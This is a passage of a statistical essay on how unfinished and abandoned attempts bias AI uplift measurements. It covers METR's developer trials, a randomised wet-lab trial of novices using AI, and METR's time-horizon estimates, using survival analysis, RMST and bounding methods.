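Becker and colleagues also repeated the analysis for programmers who had left no tasks unfinished, and found a slowdown of 21%. This gives no sign that unfinished tasks caused the result, though it doesn't restore the random comparison, because it selects programmers by what they did after assignment. Another 27 tasks had not been through code review when the study ended, so the researchers filled in the missing revision time with each group's average. Assuming instead a full extra hour for each of these tasks in one group and none in the other gave a slowdown of 14% or 23%, depending on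 which group got the extra time.

### Three losses in the later trial

Missing work was a much bigger problem in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025. The results reported in February (METR, 2026) cover 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but considers these data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

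The trial lost work at three different points, and only one of them leaves a record that survival methods can use.

| Loss | Why it happened | What the researchers have | Can survival methods help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer never enrolled | Did not want to do half their work without AI | No assigned tasks and no times | No |
| Task never submitted | Programmer did not want to risk having to do it without AI | Survey answers, but no times | No |
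| Task assigned, then abandoned | Programmer would not or could not finish it without AI | The assigned group, and the hours worked if someone recorded them | Yes, given an assumption about why work stopped |

METR cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the first two losses worse. One programmer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

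Withholding tasks can have a large effect even if programmers finish everything they submit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average saving of 30%. If she withholds two of those four, the average saving in the trial will be 22.5%. These data contain no unfinished attempts, so a Kaplan-Meier curve would not show that any tasks were missing.

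Researchers can correct for such losses only by making assumptions about work they never observed. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speed-up of about 6% and gets about 20% after adding assumed effects for the missing tasks and programmers. Its author chose values that lean towards high speed-ups, to explore how much selection might matter, and does not present 20% as a best guess.

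Survival methods require a record of how long someone worked on a task, even if they abandoned it. If a programmer drops a task as soon as she learns that she can't use AI, her time is censored at zero hours. The task is then left out of a Kaplan-Meier analysis, just as it would be left out of an average over finishers. For the programmer who completed none of the "AI disallowed" tasks, counting them as unfinished would at least record that METR had assigned them.

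Survival methods also rely on accurate recorded times, but in the later trial these were unreliable for programmers who ran several AI agents at once. Someone who supervises three agents for three hours could reasonably record either one hour or three hours for each task.

### Bounds on the twenty-person example

When the researchers know who quit and when, they can calculate how much the missing times could matter, by assuming first that quitters would have finished at the very moment they stopped and then that they would never have finished. In the twenty-person example, no combination of these assumptions removes AI's lead in the share who finish within eight hours, but the average time spent unfinished (RMST) is less certain:

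| Quitters without AI | Quitter with AI | RMST without AI | RMST with AI | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | Finishes at once | 5.3 h | 5.05 h | 0.25 h less |
| Never finish | Never finishes | 6.2 h | 5.4 h | 0.8 h less |
| Never finish | Finishes at once | 6.2 h | 5.05 h | 1.15 h less |
| Finish at once | Never finishes | 5.3 h | 5.4 h | 0.1 h more |

The difference could therefore be from 1.15 hours in AI's favour to 0.1 hours against it, before allowing for chance. Censoring the quitters gave a single figure of 0.66 hours, which hides this uncertainty. The medians are even less stable. In the last row, more than half of the people without AI finish within five hours, while the AI group takes seven hours to reach that point.

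Researchers can narrow the range if they know something about the task. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) develops worst-case bounds for medical data that cap survival after dropout at the longest time experts would expect. Here, the difference favours working without AI only if both participants who quit without AI were about to finish and the one who quit with AI needed more than 2.5 further hours. If an expert who had seen their work judged that none of the three needed more than two further hours, the difference would favour AI in every case, by between 0.05 and 0.65 hours.

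The same exercise is much harder for tasks that programmers never submitted, because nobody knows how many there were. The analyst would have to guess the number of missing records as well as the times.

### Finding out what quitters would have done

The simplest step is to record why people stop. Their explanations may be unreliable, since someone who got stuck may prefer to say he was bored. Researchers should therefore compare them with saved work or screen recordings. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* recommends checking which characteristics predict dropping out and whether they also predict the outcome. If people who had made little progress by the second hour were more likely both to quit and to run out of time, the plain Kaplan-Meier estimate probably understates how long the task takes. In small studies, researchers can also mark each departure on the survival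 curve to show when people left each arm, a practice mentioned in *Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials*.

A more direct method is to pay some of the quitters to continue. Suppose 100 people work without AI, of whom 40 finish and 20 quit. The researchers choose ten quitters at random and offer them generous pay to resume, with the clock starting from where they stopped. If two of the ten finish within the limit, about four of all 20 would have, so an estimated 44% would finish if nobody quit. The researchers should not announce the offer beforehand, or people may quit to receive it. The estimate is imperfect because some quitters will refuse and the rest may benefit from the break, but it is at least based on observing people who quit.

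Researchers can also try to prevent quitting after assignment. *The Online Laboratory* (2010), a guide to experiments on the internet, suggests starting everyone on a tedious but well-paid task, so that people likely to leave do so before the researchers assign them to an arm. The comparison is then fair, but it applies only to relatively persistent people. For drug trials, the FDA, the American regulator, has suggested letting control patients switch to the new treatment. An uplift study could similarly promise the no-AI arm free access to the tool afterwards.

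Randomising the time limit can show what participants stopped by the limit would have done with more time, but not what those who quit would have achieved. If half the participants get four hours and half get eight, the eight-hour group shows how many of those stopped at four hours would have finished with the extra time. If the two groups quit at different rates during the first four hours, the limit itself affects who quits, perhaps because people are more willing to continue when the end is near.

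Randomising pay is more informative, because it changes how many people quit for a reason unrelated to their skill. Suppose half the participants can do the task and finish at a rate of 0.2 per hour, and the other half are permanently stuck. With high pay, nobody quits. With low pay, the stuck participants quit at a rate of 0.3 per hour. After eight hours, 40% have finished at both pay levels, but a Kaplan-Meier analysis that censors quitters estimates 40% with high pay and 62% with low pay. If pay affects quitting but not how fast people work, the two estimates should agree when quitting is independent of progress, so a gap between them is evidence against independence. Tsiatis proved that nobody can test this assumption from finishing and quitting times alone, but random pay adds the information needed for this test. Even with a gap this large, a study would need at least 80 people at each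 pay level for an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more than many uplift studies have in total.

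## What the largest laboratory trial shows under different analyses

Hong and colleagues analysed their biology laboratory trial in several of the ways described so far, and the results don't all agree. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes it in a summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them science undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the best models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are now well out of date.

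Participants attempted five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the main sequence. Everyone had the necessary equipment but very few instructions. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. Participants earned an hourly wage whether or not they succeeded, plus a bonus for completing the study.

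Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Most forecasters had expected higher rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result beforehand. The median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without it, while the 17 virologists among them expected 40% and 30%.

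The table compares results for three outcomes. P is the probability, if AI made no difference, of a result at least this favourable to AI (one-sided) or at least this far from zero in either direction (two-sided).

| | Cell culture | Pipetting | Main sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with AI | 68.8% | 82% | 5.2% |
| Completed without AI | 55.3% | 78% | 6.6% |
| P for completion (one-sided) | 0.059 | 0.329 | 0.759 |
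| Median time with AI | 31 days | 2.0 days | None |
| Median time without AI | 45 days | 3.1 days | None |
| P for log-rank test (one-sided) | 0.012 | 0.016 | Not reported |
| RMST with AI | 33.29 days | 11.28 days | 52.04 days |
| RMST without AI | 39.30 days | 14.53 days | 51.93 days |
| P for RMST (two-sided) | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

At the usual 0.05 cut-off, the benefit of AI was statistically significant in two of the three tests for cell culture and in one of the three for pipetting. Restricted mean survival time (RMST) here is the average time participants went without finishing the task over about 53 days, with people who left the study censored.

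### Why the tests disagree

The P values in the table are not all comparable. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests for completion and the log-rank comparison because they wanted to know whether AI helps, but the P values for RMST are two-sided. A one-sided test counts only results in AI's favour as evidence, which roughly halves the P value when AI is ahead.

For cell culture, comparing a one-sided P value for completion with a two-sided one for RMST makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. A two-sided test of completion would give a P value of about 0.10 instead of 0.059, compared with 0.02 for RMST. The two-sided log-rank P value would be about 0.024, so the log-rank and RMST analyses, which both measure time, agree with each other but not with the analysis of completion.

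The completion test compares only how many people succeeded, which was 53 of 77 with AI and 42 of 76 without. People with AI also tended to succeed sooner, and the analyses of time account for both differences.

The completion result is also close enough to the 0.05 cut-off for the choice of test to matter. Hong and colleagues originally planned a standard comparison of two proportions, but replaced it with Fisher's exact test before they knew who had used AI, because the standard test is unreliable when few people succeed. That was a good reason to change the test for the main sequence, but less so for cell culture, where 95 people succeeded. For cell culture, the original test would have given a one-sided P of about 0.04 in its simplest form, or 0.06 with a common correction for small samples. A reader who treats 0.05 as the border between an effect and no effect would draw opposite conclusions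 from the two.

For pipetting, the choice between one-sided and two-sided tests explains little of the difference between the log-rank and RMST results. With two-sided tests, the p-value is about 0.03 for log-rank and 0.36 for RMST. They differ because the two methods weight the same records differently. Most people who mastered pipetting did so within a few days, and those with AI were typically about a day ahead. The log-rank test depends on the order of the successes, not the time between them, so a consistent lead in the first week counts heavily even if it is only a few hours.

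Most of the days in each arm's RMST come from participants who never succeeded. About 22% of the arm without AI and 18% of the AI arm did not reach the full standard. If each counts as 53 days, they contribute roughly 12 of the 14.5 days without AI and 10 of the 11.3 with it. One more or one fewer such person changes an arm's average by about 0.7 days, so a one-day speedup among those who succeeded is too small to distinguish from chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 days less with AI to almost four days more.

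Many of those long times may not reflect continued effort. On the second day, after seeing how few people met the pipetting standard, Hong and colleagues introduced an easier one that let people move on to other tasks. Anyone who hadn't met the easier standard by day 10 could move on too. People could keep trying for the full standard, but they no longer had to meet it, so the 53 days recorded for someone who lost interest in the first week are weak evidence about pipetting. The log-rank result seems more informative. It supports the claim that AI helped people learn to pipette about a day sooner, but not that it enabled more people to learn.

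Both findings are weaker than they appear from their P values because Hong and colleagues tested five tasks and did not adjust for the number of tests, arguing that each task represents a distinct skill. If AI had no effect on any of five unrelated tasks, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one gave a P value below 0.05. A strict correction multiplies each P value by five, which raises even the one-sided log-rank result for cell culture to 0.06. They had also labelled the time analyses exploratory in advance.

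### The main sequence

For the main sequence, there was no detectable difference under any of the methods, mostly because so few people finished. The median time to finish can't be calculated because more than nine in ten people in each arm never finished. RMST was 0.11 days longer with AI, which favours working without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.30 days shorter with AI to 1.52 days longer.

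The interval for the difference in RMST is less than three days wide in a 53-day study, but it still includes the effect of AI doubling the completion rate. The five participants who finished without AI lowered their arm's RMST by only 1.08 days in total, which implies that they finished around day 37 on average. If AI had doubled the share who completed the sequence without changing when they finished, RMST would have fallen by about another 1.1 days. The uncertainty is easier to see in the ratio of completion rates, which was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

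The completion test could not have detected a moderate effect either. Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, so about 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed for a one-sided P below 0.05. The formula in the section on estimands requires 66 completions to detect a doubling in the rate of finishing, but only nine people across both groups completed the sequence. At that completion rate, a trial would need about 1,100 participants to reach 66 completions.

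Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI arm would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. Active Site says the numbers are low because the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each one. That is true only if each chance is calculated among people who succeeded at the tasks before it. Multiplying the overall success rates for each task predicts that 1.2% would finish without AI and 2.0% with it. These predictions are well below the actual figures because the same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks.

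This overlap also helps explain how AI users could do better at most tasks but no better at the sequence. Fourteen people with AI produced the virus, compared with nine without it. But only four of those fourteen also succeeded at both other tasks, while five of the nine did. The extra successes at virus production did not come from people who could also assemble DNA, though with such small numbers that may be chance.

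### "Six days earlier"

The difference in RMST for cell culture was 6.02 days (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 11.05). For several reasons, this does not mean that people with AI grew their cells six days earlier.

Most of the six-day gap probably came from people who would not have finished without AI. If AI never stopped anyone from succeeding, about ten of the 53 successful AI users needed it to succeed. In a rough calculation from the published averages, which ignores censoring, 3.7 of the six days come from the higher completion rate and 2.3 from faster completion among those who finished. By the same calculation, finishers took about four days less with AI, averaging 24 days instead of 28. The finishers in the two groups may also differ in skill.

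The medians suggest a much larger effect, at 31 days with AI and 45 without. Only 55% of the people without AI succeeded, so their curve reached the halfway point shortly before the study ended, when it was falling slowly. If about five fewer of them had succeeded, there might have been no median. The confidence interval for that median starts at 35 days and has no upper limit. An analyst could therefore justifiably report a difference of four, six or fourteen days.

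These are calendar days, including nights and weekends. The study fitted 39 sessions into 53 days, so six days correspond to between four and five sessions, or about 18 hours in the laboratory. If the time limit had been four weeks longer, with no further successes, the figure would have risen by almost four days.

An accurate version would be: "Over 53 days, people assigned to AI spent an average of about six fewer days without having completed the cell culture task." The sentence should also give the confidence interval, the two completion rates and how the analysis treats people who left.

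### People who left

Hong and colleagues defined a "per-protocol" group of 128 people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early. The other 25 (13 with AI and 12 without) had left or attended too few sessions. They still attended roughly 27 sessions on average, judging by the attendance figures for the whole study and the per-protocol group.

The main analysis of completion kept these 25 people in their assigned arms and counted them as failures unless they had already succeeded. None had completed the main sequence, but the published ratios imply that four had completed cell culture, two in each arm. The analysis of times used the hypothetical strategy and censored people when they left.

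Dropouts were split so evenly between the arms that the way each analysis handles them does not explain why the analyses of cell culture disagree. Even if the 21 people who left without completing it had all left on the first day, when censoring makes the most difference, counting them as unfinished until the end would raise RMST in both arms and reduce the gap only from 6.0 days to about 5.0. Most of them stayed much longer.

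Excluding the 25 people changes the result more. Among the 128 who attended regularly, about 80% completed cell culture with AI and 63% without it. The gap grows from 13.6 to 17.2 points because most of the people excluded had failed, and the one-sided P value falls from 0.059 to 0.025. But access to AI may affect whether a discouraged novice keeps coming, so the comparison that includes everyone is safer.

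The completion rate for cell culture would be higher with AI under any assumption about the people who left before completing it, but the lead could be very small. In the case least favourable to AI, all ten people who left the group without AI would have succeeded, and none of the eleven who left the AI group would have. The completion rates would then be 68.8% with AI and 68.4% without it. In the opposite case, the AI group would lead by 28 points. These bounds do not account for chance.

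Better information about the participants could have narrowed this range. A standard test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture well, and each standard deviation in score was associated with 1.9 times the odds of succeeding. Previous experience in biology predicted almost nothing. The test could have been given on the first day at no extra cost, but participants took it at the end of the study, and only 127 of them did. Scores are missing for about as many people as left or attended too little, and these are presumably much the same people.

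### Overlapping tasks

Quitting the study was less common than quitting a task. Participants could choose what to work on each day, so someone could give up on assembling DNA in the third week and spend the remaining time on cells. That person stayed in the analysis as "still unfinished" until the end. The time curves therefore combine the two views described earlier, censoring people who quit the study and counting people who quit a task as failures.

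This freedom also makes the time for any one task hard to interpret. A person may finish cell culture sooner because AI made it easier, or because they put off something else. DNA assembly was the only task at which AI users succeeded less often (16% against 18%). That would fit a shift of effort towards cell culture, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A chatbot that helps someone plan the eight weeks better provides real uplift, but that isn't the same as helping them grow cells faster.

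The tasks also opened on different dates, with RNA measurement available only from session 23. The time limits in the RMST analysis were about 53 days for cell culture, 44 for DNA assembly, 39 for virus production and 23 for RNA measurement, which suggests that time was counted from the date each task opened to the group. The 0.77-day difference in RNA measurement is therefore out of about 23 days, while the six-day difference in cell culture is out of about 53, so it would make little sense to add or average them.

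Virus production is further complicated because participants first had to show that they could keep cells alive. If the time spent trying to qualify were counted, AI could shorten the recorded time just by getting people through cell culture sooner. Measuring from when each person qualified would avoid this, but AI would have influenced who was in the groups being compared. Hong and colleagues warn that they cannot cleanly separate AI's effect on an individual task from the effects of prerequisites, timing and participants' own choices. The main sequence avoids some of these problems because it covers all three core tasks from the start of the study, but it also has the fewest completions.

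### Pooling the five tasks

No single task showed clearly whether AI affected completion, so Hong and colleagues combined all five in a Bayesian model that they designed after the trial. The model accounts for each participant's skill and each task's difficulty, and it estimates a separate AI effect for each task. It treats the five effects as related, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on results from the others. For a "typical" task, the model estimates that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, which runs from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. Active Site gives a slightly different range, 0.69 to 2.4.

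A simpler way to pool the tasks is to add up the successes. People with AI completed an average of 1.95 of the five tasks, only 15% more than the 1.70 completed by people without it. This total gives most weight to pipetting and cell culture, where most of the successes were. Pipetting also leaves little room for improvement, because 78% of people succeeded without AI and even a perfect tool could multiply that rate by at most 1.29. The ratio of 1.4 can therefore describe only harder tasks, for which the trial has the least data.

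The pooled ratio of 1.4 also does not estimate how much AI would increase the number of novices who can complete the whole sequence, which is what a reader worried about misuse would want to know. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three successive stages, the chance of completing all three would be 2.7 times as high. The observed ratio for the main sequence was 0.79, but its interval is wide enough to include 1.4 and only just excludes 2.7.

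### Counting steps

AI looks best when the analysis records how far each person got. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and AI users were ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of DNA assembly. In Active Site's summary, the count is 16 out of 17.

The 21 out of 22 steps at which the AI group was ahead are not separate pieces of evidence. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task also counts at the first four, so an early lead tends to carry over to later steps. People with AI were more likely to start tasks, and that alone could put them ahead at several steps in a row. Hong and colleagues' ordinal models avoid counting the same progress more than once by using only each person's furthest step. They give a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This is roughly as strong as a one-sided P value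 between 0.04 and 0.19. The evidence favours AI for all four tasks but is not conclusive for most of them.

The size of the lead also depends on where the researchers placed the marker. Hong and colleagues set an intermediate milestone for each task in advance:

| Task | Milestone, with AI | Milestone, without AI | Completed, with AI | Completed, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 75% | 64% | 69% | 55% |
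| DNA assembly | 29% | 24% | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 13% | 13% | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 18% | 9% | 10% | 7% |

In DNA assembly, AI users were ahead at the milestone but behind at the end. In virus production, they were ahead only at the end. More AI users met the final standard for virus production than passed its milestone, so the milestone was not really a step toward the final standard. The ordinal model uses an easier threshold in its place.

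How a step is scored can matter even more. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the AI users' notebooks and chat transcripts for DNA assembly. One step was to request the correct materials, and 56 of the 77 AI users had passed it, but many of them had requested other items along with the correct ones. When the researchers rescored the step by what each person used in their last attempt, only 29 had chosen both the right materials and a suitable method.

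This changes the explanation for the low success rate. The twelve AI users who completed the task are 21% of 56, which suggests that most people knew what to do but lacked the manual skill. They are 41% of 29, which makes bad advice or poor choices look like a much larger part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice at this stage, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The rescored count shows that an arm with more "correct requests" may not have made more correct choices. It does not show how AI affected the step, because that requires scoring the arm without AI in the same way.

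### Which conclusions hold

Under every analysis, mid-2025 AI did not enable a large share of novices to complete the main sequence in this setting. Even if all 13 AI users who left or attended too little had completed it, the completion rate among AI users would have been 22%, below the median forecast of 27% and well below the 40% that Hong and colleagues had planned for.

The trial does not show whether AI raised or lowered the small share of participants who completed the sequence. The difference was not statistically significant, but calling this "no uplift" would be inaccurate because the data are compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by three quarters.

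For cell culture, AI users were ahead on completion, median time and RMST, and they remain ahead under the worst-case assumption about people who left. It is therefore fairly safe to say that AI users did better among these 153 people. It is less certain that another group would show the same advantage, because statistical significance depends on which test is used, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, whether the analysis corrects for multiple tasks, and whether it excludes poor attenders. The size of the advantage is even less certain. For pipetting, only the claim that AI users started faster has much support. For the other tasks, the results are consistent with both a useful benefit and none.

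A researcher who helped run the trial, writing for METR (2026), similarly sees signs that AI helped at individual steps but no significant effect from end to end. The researcher adds that a trial like this measures what people can do with a model they may still be learning to use. For example, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. In the other arm, four people admitted using AI at least once despite the ban, which would slightly reduce any measured difference.

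The completion rate for the main sequence was the result that influenced estimates of risk. Parry and colleagues told 65 of their forecasters the outcome and surveyed them again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small reduction is reasonable for someone who had expected 27% of AI users to succeed, but harder to justify for someone who had expected 10%, because 10% is within the confidence interval for the AI arm's completion rate (about 2% to 13%).

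## How unfinished attempts affect AI time horizons

METR's time horizons compare AI agents with people on the same tasks, and both often fail. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes but counts an agent's failures against the agent, and both choices affect the resulting time horizon.

### How METR builds a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), an early version of METR's paper on time horizons. The paper used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 came from the HCAST collection and took between one minute and about 30 hours. The other seven were research problems from the RE-Bench collection.

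METR paid professionals with about five years' experience, called baseliners, to attempt the HCAST tasks. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For times of 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is about 3.7.

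Only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) on the two longer collections succeeded. Elsewhere the paper counts 454 attempts, which would make the success rate 63%. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves, for example from similar tasks that somebody had completed.

RE-Bench avoids the problem of non-finishers by setting a fixed working time instead of a standard that people must reach. Baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, and every task counts as eight hours long. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for about eight hours.

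Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is one hour, the agent succeeds on 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 33% at two-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks.

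Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper but now long out of date, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Across models released since 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, 95% confidence interval 171 to 249).

### Why METR leaves out failed human attempts

One reason was the cost of the many extra attempts METR would have needed to estimate how the chance of success on each task rises with time. The other was that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Some lacked the right expertise, and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early, because they could then move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

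These reasons justify ignoring some failures but not others. If a task is meant for someone who can program graphics chips, the time spent by a person who can't is irrelevant to its length. But if someone got bored and quit after four hours, the task would have taken them at least that long, and discarding their attempt makes the task look shorter. Quick guesses would do little harm in an analysis that counted failures as minimum times, because a person who leaves after six minutes adds only six minutes to the total time worked.

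Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out baseliners' failed attempts understates what AI can do. They consider the problem worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeeded.

Long attempts were also more likely to be cut off. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so someone who needed twelve had good reason to stop at eight. To show how much this could matter, the following calculation assumes that everyone still working at eight hours stops, and that completion times are log-normal with the spread METR later found among successful baseliners (about 80% of them within a factor of three of the task's length).

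| Typical time with no cut-off | Share who finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of finishers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Over 99% | 1.0 hour |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

A 16-hour task would look only slightly longer than an eight-hour one. The task lengths METR uses are less compressed, since some are well above eight hours, but any cut-off reduces the apparent length of long tasks more than that of short ones.

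In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa agreed that treating the time spent on a failed attempt as a minimum would increase the estimated task lengths. Kwa defended leaving failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and thought it most important to treat all tasks consistently. Kwa also noted that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher than the geometric means.

### One task, several lengths

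Suppose three people attempt a task. One succeeds after two hours, one gives up after four, and one is still unsuccessful after eight. The same three records can give very different lengths:

| Method | Task length |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | 2 hours |
| Failures as minimum times, log-normal, geometric mean | 6.3 hours |
| Failures as minimum times, constant hazard, geometric mean | 7.9 hours |
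| Failures as minimum times, constant hazard, ordinary mean | 14 hours |

The 14 hours is the total time worked divided by the number of completions. It is not directly comparable with METR's two hours, because METR uses geometric means. Under a constant hazard, the geometric mean is about 56% of the arithmetic mean, which gives 7.9 hours. The log-normal estimate assumes the same spread as in the previous table. When both figures are geometric means, accounting for the failures makes this task three or four times as long, rather than seven.

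With only one success, all of these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 14-hour estimate runs from roughly 4 hours to more than 500. If nobody had succeeded, the constant-hazard estimate would be infinite, and METR would have to use data from other tasks or ask an expert, as it already does.

The two-hour figure could also be right if both failures came from people who lacked the necessary skill. METR recorded baseliners' screens and reviewed the recordings, so it could in principle sort the failures by cause. An analyst could then exclude people who were unqualified for a task and assume the rest needed more time than they spent.

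ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. This increase is far smaller than in the three-person example, perhaps because most tasks had more successes or shorter failed attempts. It is still substantial, and at the top of the range it equals three or four months of progress if horizons double every seven months.

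### What happens to the trend

If every task is really 1.4 times as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon is 1.4 times as long too. A one-hour horizon would become 84 minutes, and a later model's two-hour horizon would become 168 minutes. The second is still double the first, so the doubling time does not change.

The doubling time does change if long tasks need a larger correction than short ones. Suppose the corrected length is

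corrected length = c × (recorded length)^b

On a logarithmic scale, c moves all the tasks by the same distance and b multiplies the gaps between them. The logistic curve fits exactly as well as before, each horizon changes in the same way as the task lengths, and the doubling time is divided by b. With b equal to 1.1, a doubling time of seven months becomes 6.4 months.

Even that small change would require a large error, because METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. For b to be 1.1 over the whole range, the correction for the longest tasks would have to be 2.5 times the correction for the shortest (10,000^0.1). Kwa argues from this wide range that errors related to task length would barely affect the long-run trend. ErnestScribbler's results are consistent with this, since doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

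The recent trend is less certain because recent models differ mainly on long tasks. Suppose one-hour tasks are timed correctly, but tasks recorded as eight hours really take sixteen. Going from one hour to eight is three doublings, and going from one hour to sixteen is four. If models take 21 months to progress from the one-hour tasks to the longer ones, correcting the error reduces the doubling time over that period from seven months to just over five.

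Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with a similar concern. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would make those tasks look too short compared with easy ones even if everybody finished. The published data can't rule this out.

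### METR's checks and the longer tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In March, METR tested how much its horizons depended on the analysis. Accounting for failed baseliners was among the changes it considered reasonable but could not include. The changes it did test mostly lowered the 50% horizons of recent models:

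| Change | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting | Up to 20% lower |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Using only private tasks | Usually 5–10% either way, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correcting for random error in task lengths | About 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

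The choice of curve matters because agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. To fit those failures, a logistic curve has to slope more gently, which raises its estimated success rate on long tasks. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change had improved its record.

Random error in task lengths also tends to raise the longest horizons. The tasks that look longest include some whose baseliners happened to be slow or whose estimates happened to be too high, so their true lengths are probably shorter on average. Leaving out failed attempts tends to lower horizons. If correcting for random error lowers horizons by 30% and correcting for failed attempts raises them by 28% to 47%, the two corrections nearly cancel, leaving horizons between 10% lower and 3% higher. This estimate is rough because the corrections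 come from separate analyses and may overlap.

METR considered task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. A different set of similar tasks could often double or halve a horizon. Who attempts the tasks can matter even more. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers.

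By September 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its task collection had too few long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer than those in the original collection.

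Estimating a task's length avoids having to decide how to count people who fail, but it introduces other errors. METR's March analysis found that about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single successful attempt. Estimates can also be too low because the recorded times they are based on leave out failures. An expert who compares a new task with one recorded as four hours will underestimate the new task if the recorded one really takes six.

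Some of the open-ended tasks have no obvious finishing point. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. How long a human would take to complete such work would depend on how good an evaluation has to be.

### The time horizon of the baseliners

METR can calculate a horizon for people in the same way as for an agent, by counting their failures and fitting a curve. Kwa and colleagues found that the baseliners' horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid for up to eight hours of work.

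Kwa and colleagues consider 1.5 hours an artificially low measure of human ability because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up. A baseliner who abandoned a six-hour task after 20 minutes to earn more elsewhere is counted as unable to do it. If the figure were fair, AI agents would have overtaken skilled professionals long ago, since Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026.

METR also treats failures inconsistently in this figure. It uses only successful attempts to set the length of each task, but counts all attempts when measuring how often people succeed at that length. A person can therefore fail a "two-hour task" after working on it for six hours.

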